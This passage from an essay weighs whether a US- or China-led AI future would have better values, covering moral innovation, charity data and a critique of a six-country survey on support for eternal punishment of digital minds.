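Bargaining can also make the future worse. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his galaxies. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the world is worse by his standards than if she had never existed. If he gives in, he loses resources he would have used well. Forethought warns that, on views that give suffering much more weight than happiness, even a few such threats could destroy most of the future's value.

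### Does moral innovation favour the West?

Some people who prefer an American lead argue that the West is better at discovering and spreading better values. In recent centuries, people have given increasing weight to the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities, animals and future generations. On this view, most of these changes began in the West. Movements that try to extend moral concern further, such as effective altruism, which uses evidence to find the best ways to help others, are also more prominent there. A free and varied society can test strange new ideas, which matters because the best values for a world with AI may well seem strange to us.

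Some also point to charity. In 2016, the Charities Aid Foundation compared 24 countries and found that individual donations came to 1.44 percent of national income in the United States and 0.03 percent in China, the lowest share. But this is better evidence of how people help than of how much they care, because many Chinese people expect families or the government to do what charities do in America, and scandals have damaged trust in Chinese charities.

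China has its own tradition of impartial ethics. In the fifth century BC, the philosopher Mozi taught that people should care about everyone equally and judge policies by whether they benefit the world. English utilitarians said something similar more than two thousand years later. But Mozi's school died out as an organised movement, so defenders of the West could reply that having an idea matters less than continuing to hold it and act on it.

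A deeper objection is that we judge moral progress by the values it gave us. If history had produced different values, we would probably call that progress too. Forethought suggests that if China had industrialized first, modern values might be less individualistic. The liberal trend could also depend on an economy that needs educated workers, in which case it might not continue once AI does their work.

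A country's past progress on human rights may also be a poor guide to how it would treat animals and digital minds. Women, workers and ethnic minorities could protest, strike and argue for themselves, but animals can't, and engineers could design digital minds that never complained. Western concern for animals has not prevented factory farming, and Americans eat much more meat per person than Chinese people do.

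Some people in the West are also unwilling to change their minds. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026), by Althaus and colleagues, notes that about 30 percent of Americans would side with their religion if it conflicted with science. The people who develop new moral ideas are a small minority in any country, and most Americans have never heard of effective altruism. So the argument is mostly about institutions that let minorities think, publish and persuade. It gives much less support to the claim that the average American's values are better than the average Chinese person's.

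### Who would create a hell?

The West also has many believers in eternal punishment. In a survey described by Earls (2021), 60 percent of Americans under 50 and 51 percent of older Americans said hell is a real place where some people will be punished forever. People who believe that God punishes others don't necessarily want to do so themselves, and most theologians would consider it blasphemous to try. But a powerful AI might let people inflict such punishment by keeping digital minds in pain indefinitely.

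To find out who would want this, Althaus and colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and kept the answers of 1,084. They counted people as consistent supporters of eternal punishment if they did all of the following:

- agreed with a statement such as that we should create hell if it doesn't exist, to make all evil people suffer forever
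- chose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain
- said that at least 1 percent of the world's people deserve unbearable pain forever

About 16 to 19 percent of Chinese respondents and 10 to 14 percent of Americans met this standard, depending on which of three similar statements the researchers used. Most people in China aren't religious, so the desire for eternal punishment evidently doesn't require belief in hell. Taken at face value, the result counts against a Chinese-led future, the opposite of what we might expect from the two countries' religious beliefs.

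However, the gap may not be real. If each of the six countries supplied an equal share of the 1,084 people, chance could produce a gap of about 7 percentage points between two countries. The researchers also recruited the Americans and the British through one company, Prolific, and the Chinese through another, Positly. In the Prolific sample, 39 percent of Americans were atheist or agnostic, compared with about 14 percent in a separate American sample from Positly. The Positly figure was much closer to the true share among all Americans. A more religious American sample might have given different answers about hell.

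Careless answers are another problem. Before the researchers removed unreliable respondents, a quarter of the Chinese participants said that at least 58 percent of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever. Afterwards, a quarter of those remaining still said that at least 10 percent did. Many answers also contradicted one another. In China and the three mainly Muslim countries, 51 to 57 percent of participants agreed that we should create hell, but far fewer also said that at least 1 percent of people deserved unbearable pain and chose "Forever" as its duration.

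Random clicking can't easily explain the consistent supporters, because only about 4 percent of random answers would meet the standard (a 3 in 7 chance of agreeing with the statement, times a 1 in 11 chance of choosing "Forever"). But people who tended to agree with any statement and to choose the most extreme option would meet it much more often, and Chinese respondents showed signs of agreeing too readily in the polls about AI. Some people may also have read the questions quickly and wanted to express how much they disliked evil. The professional translations may not have meant exactly the same thing in every language.

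Even if the true figures were the same in both countries, 10 percent would be alarming, because a few people with enough power could do great harm. Suppose such people controlled 1 percent of the future's resources and used them to create suffering, while everyone else used theirs to create happiness. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, the upper end of MacAskill's estimate, the future loses about a tenth of its value. If it counts 99 times as much, the suffering cancels all the happiness. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* also warns that fanatics may be especially unwilling to reflect or trade, since they tend to see compromise as betrayal. So the five-point gap between the two publics probably matters less than whether anyone who wants to punish people forever could gain the power to do it.
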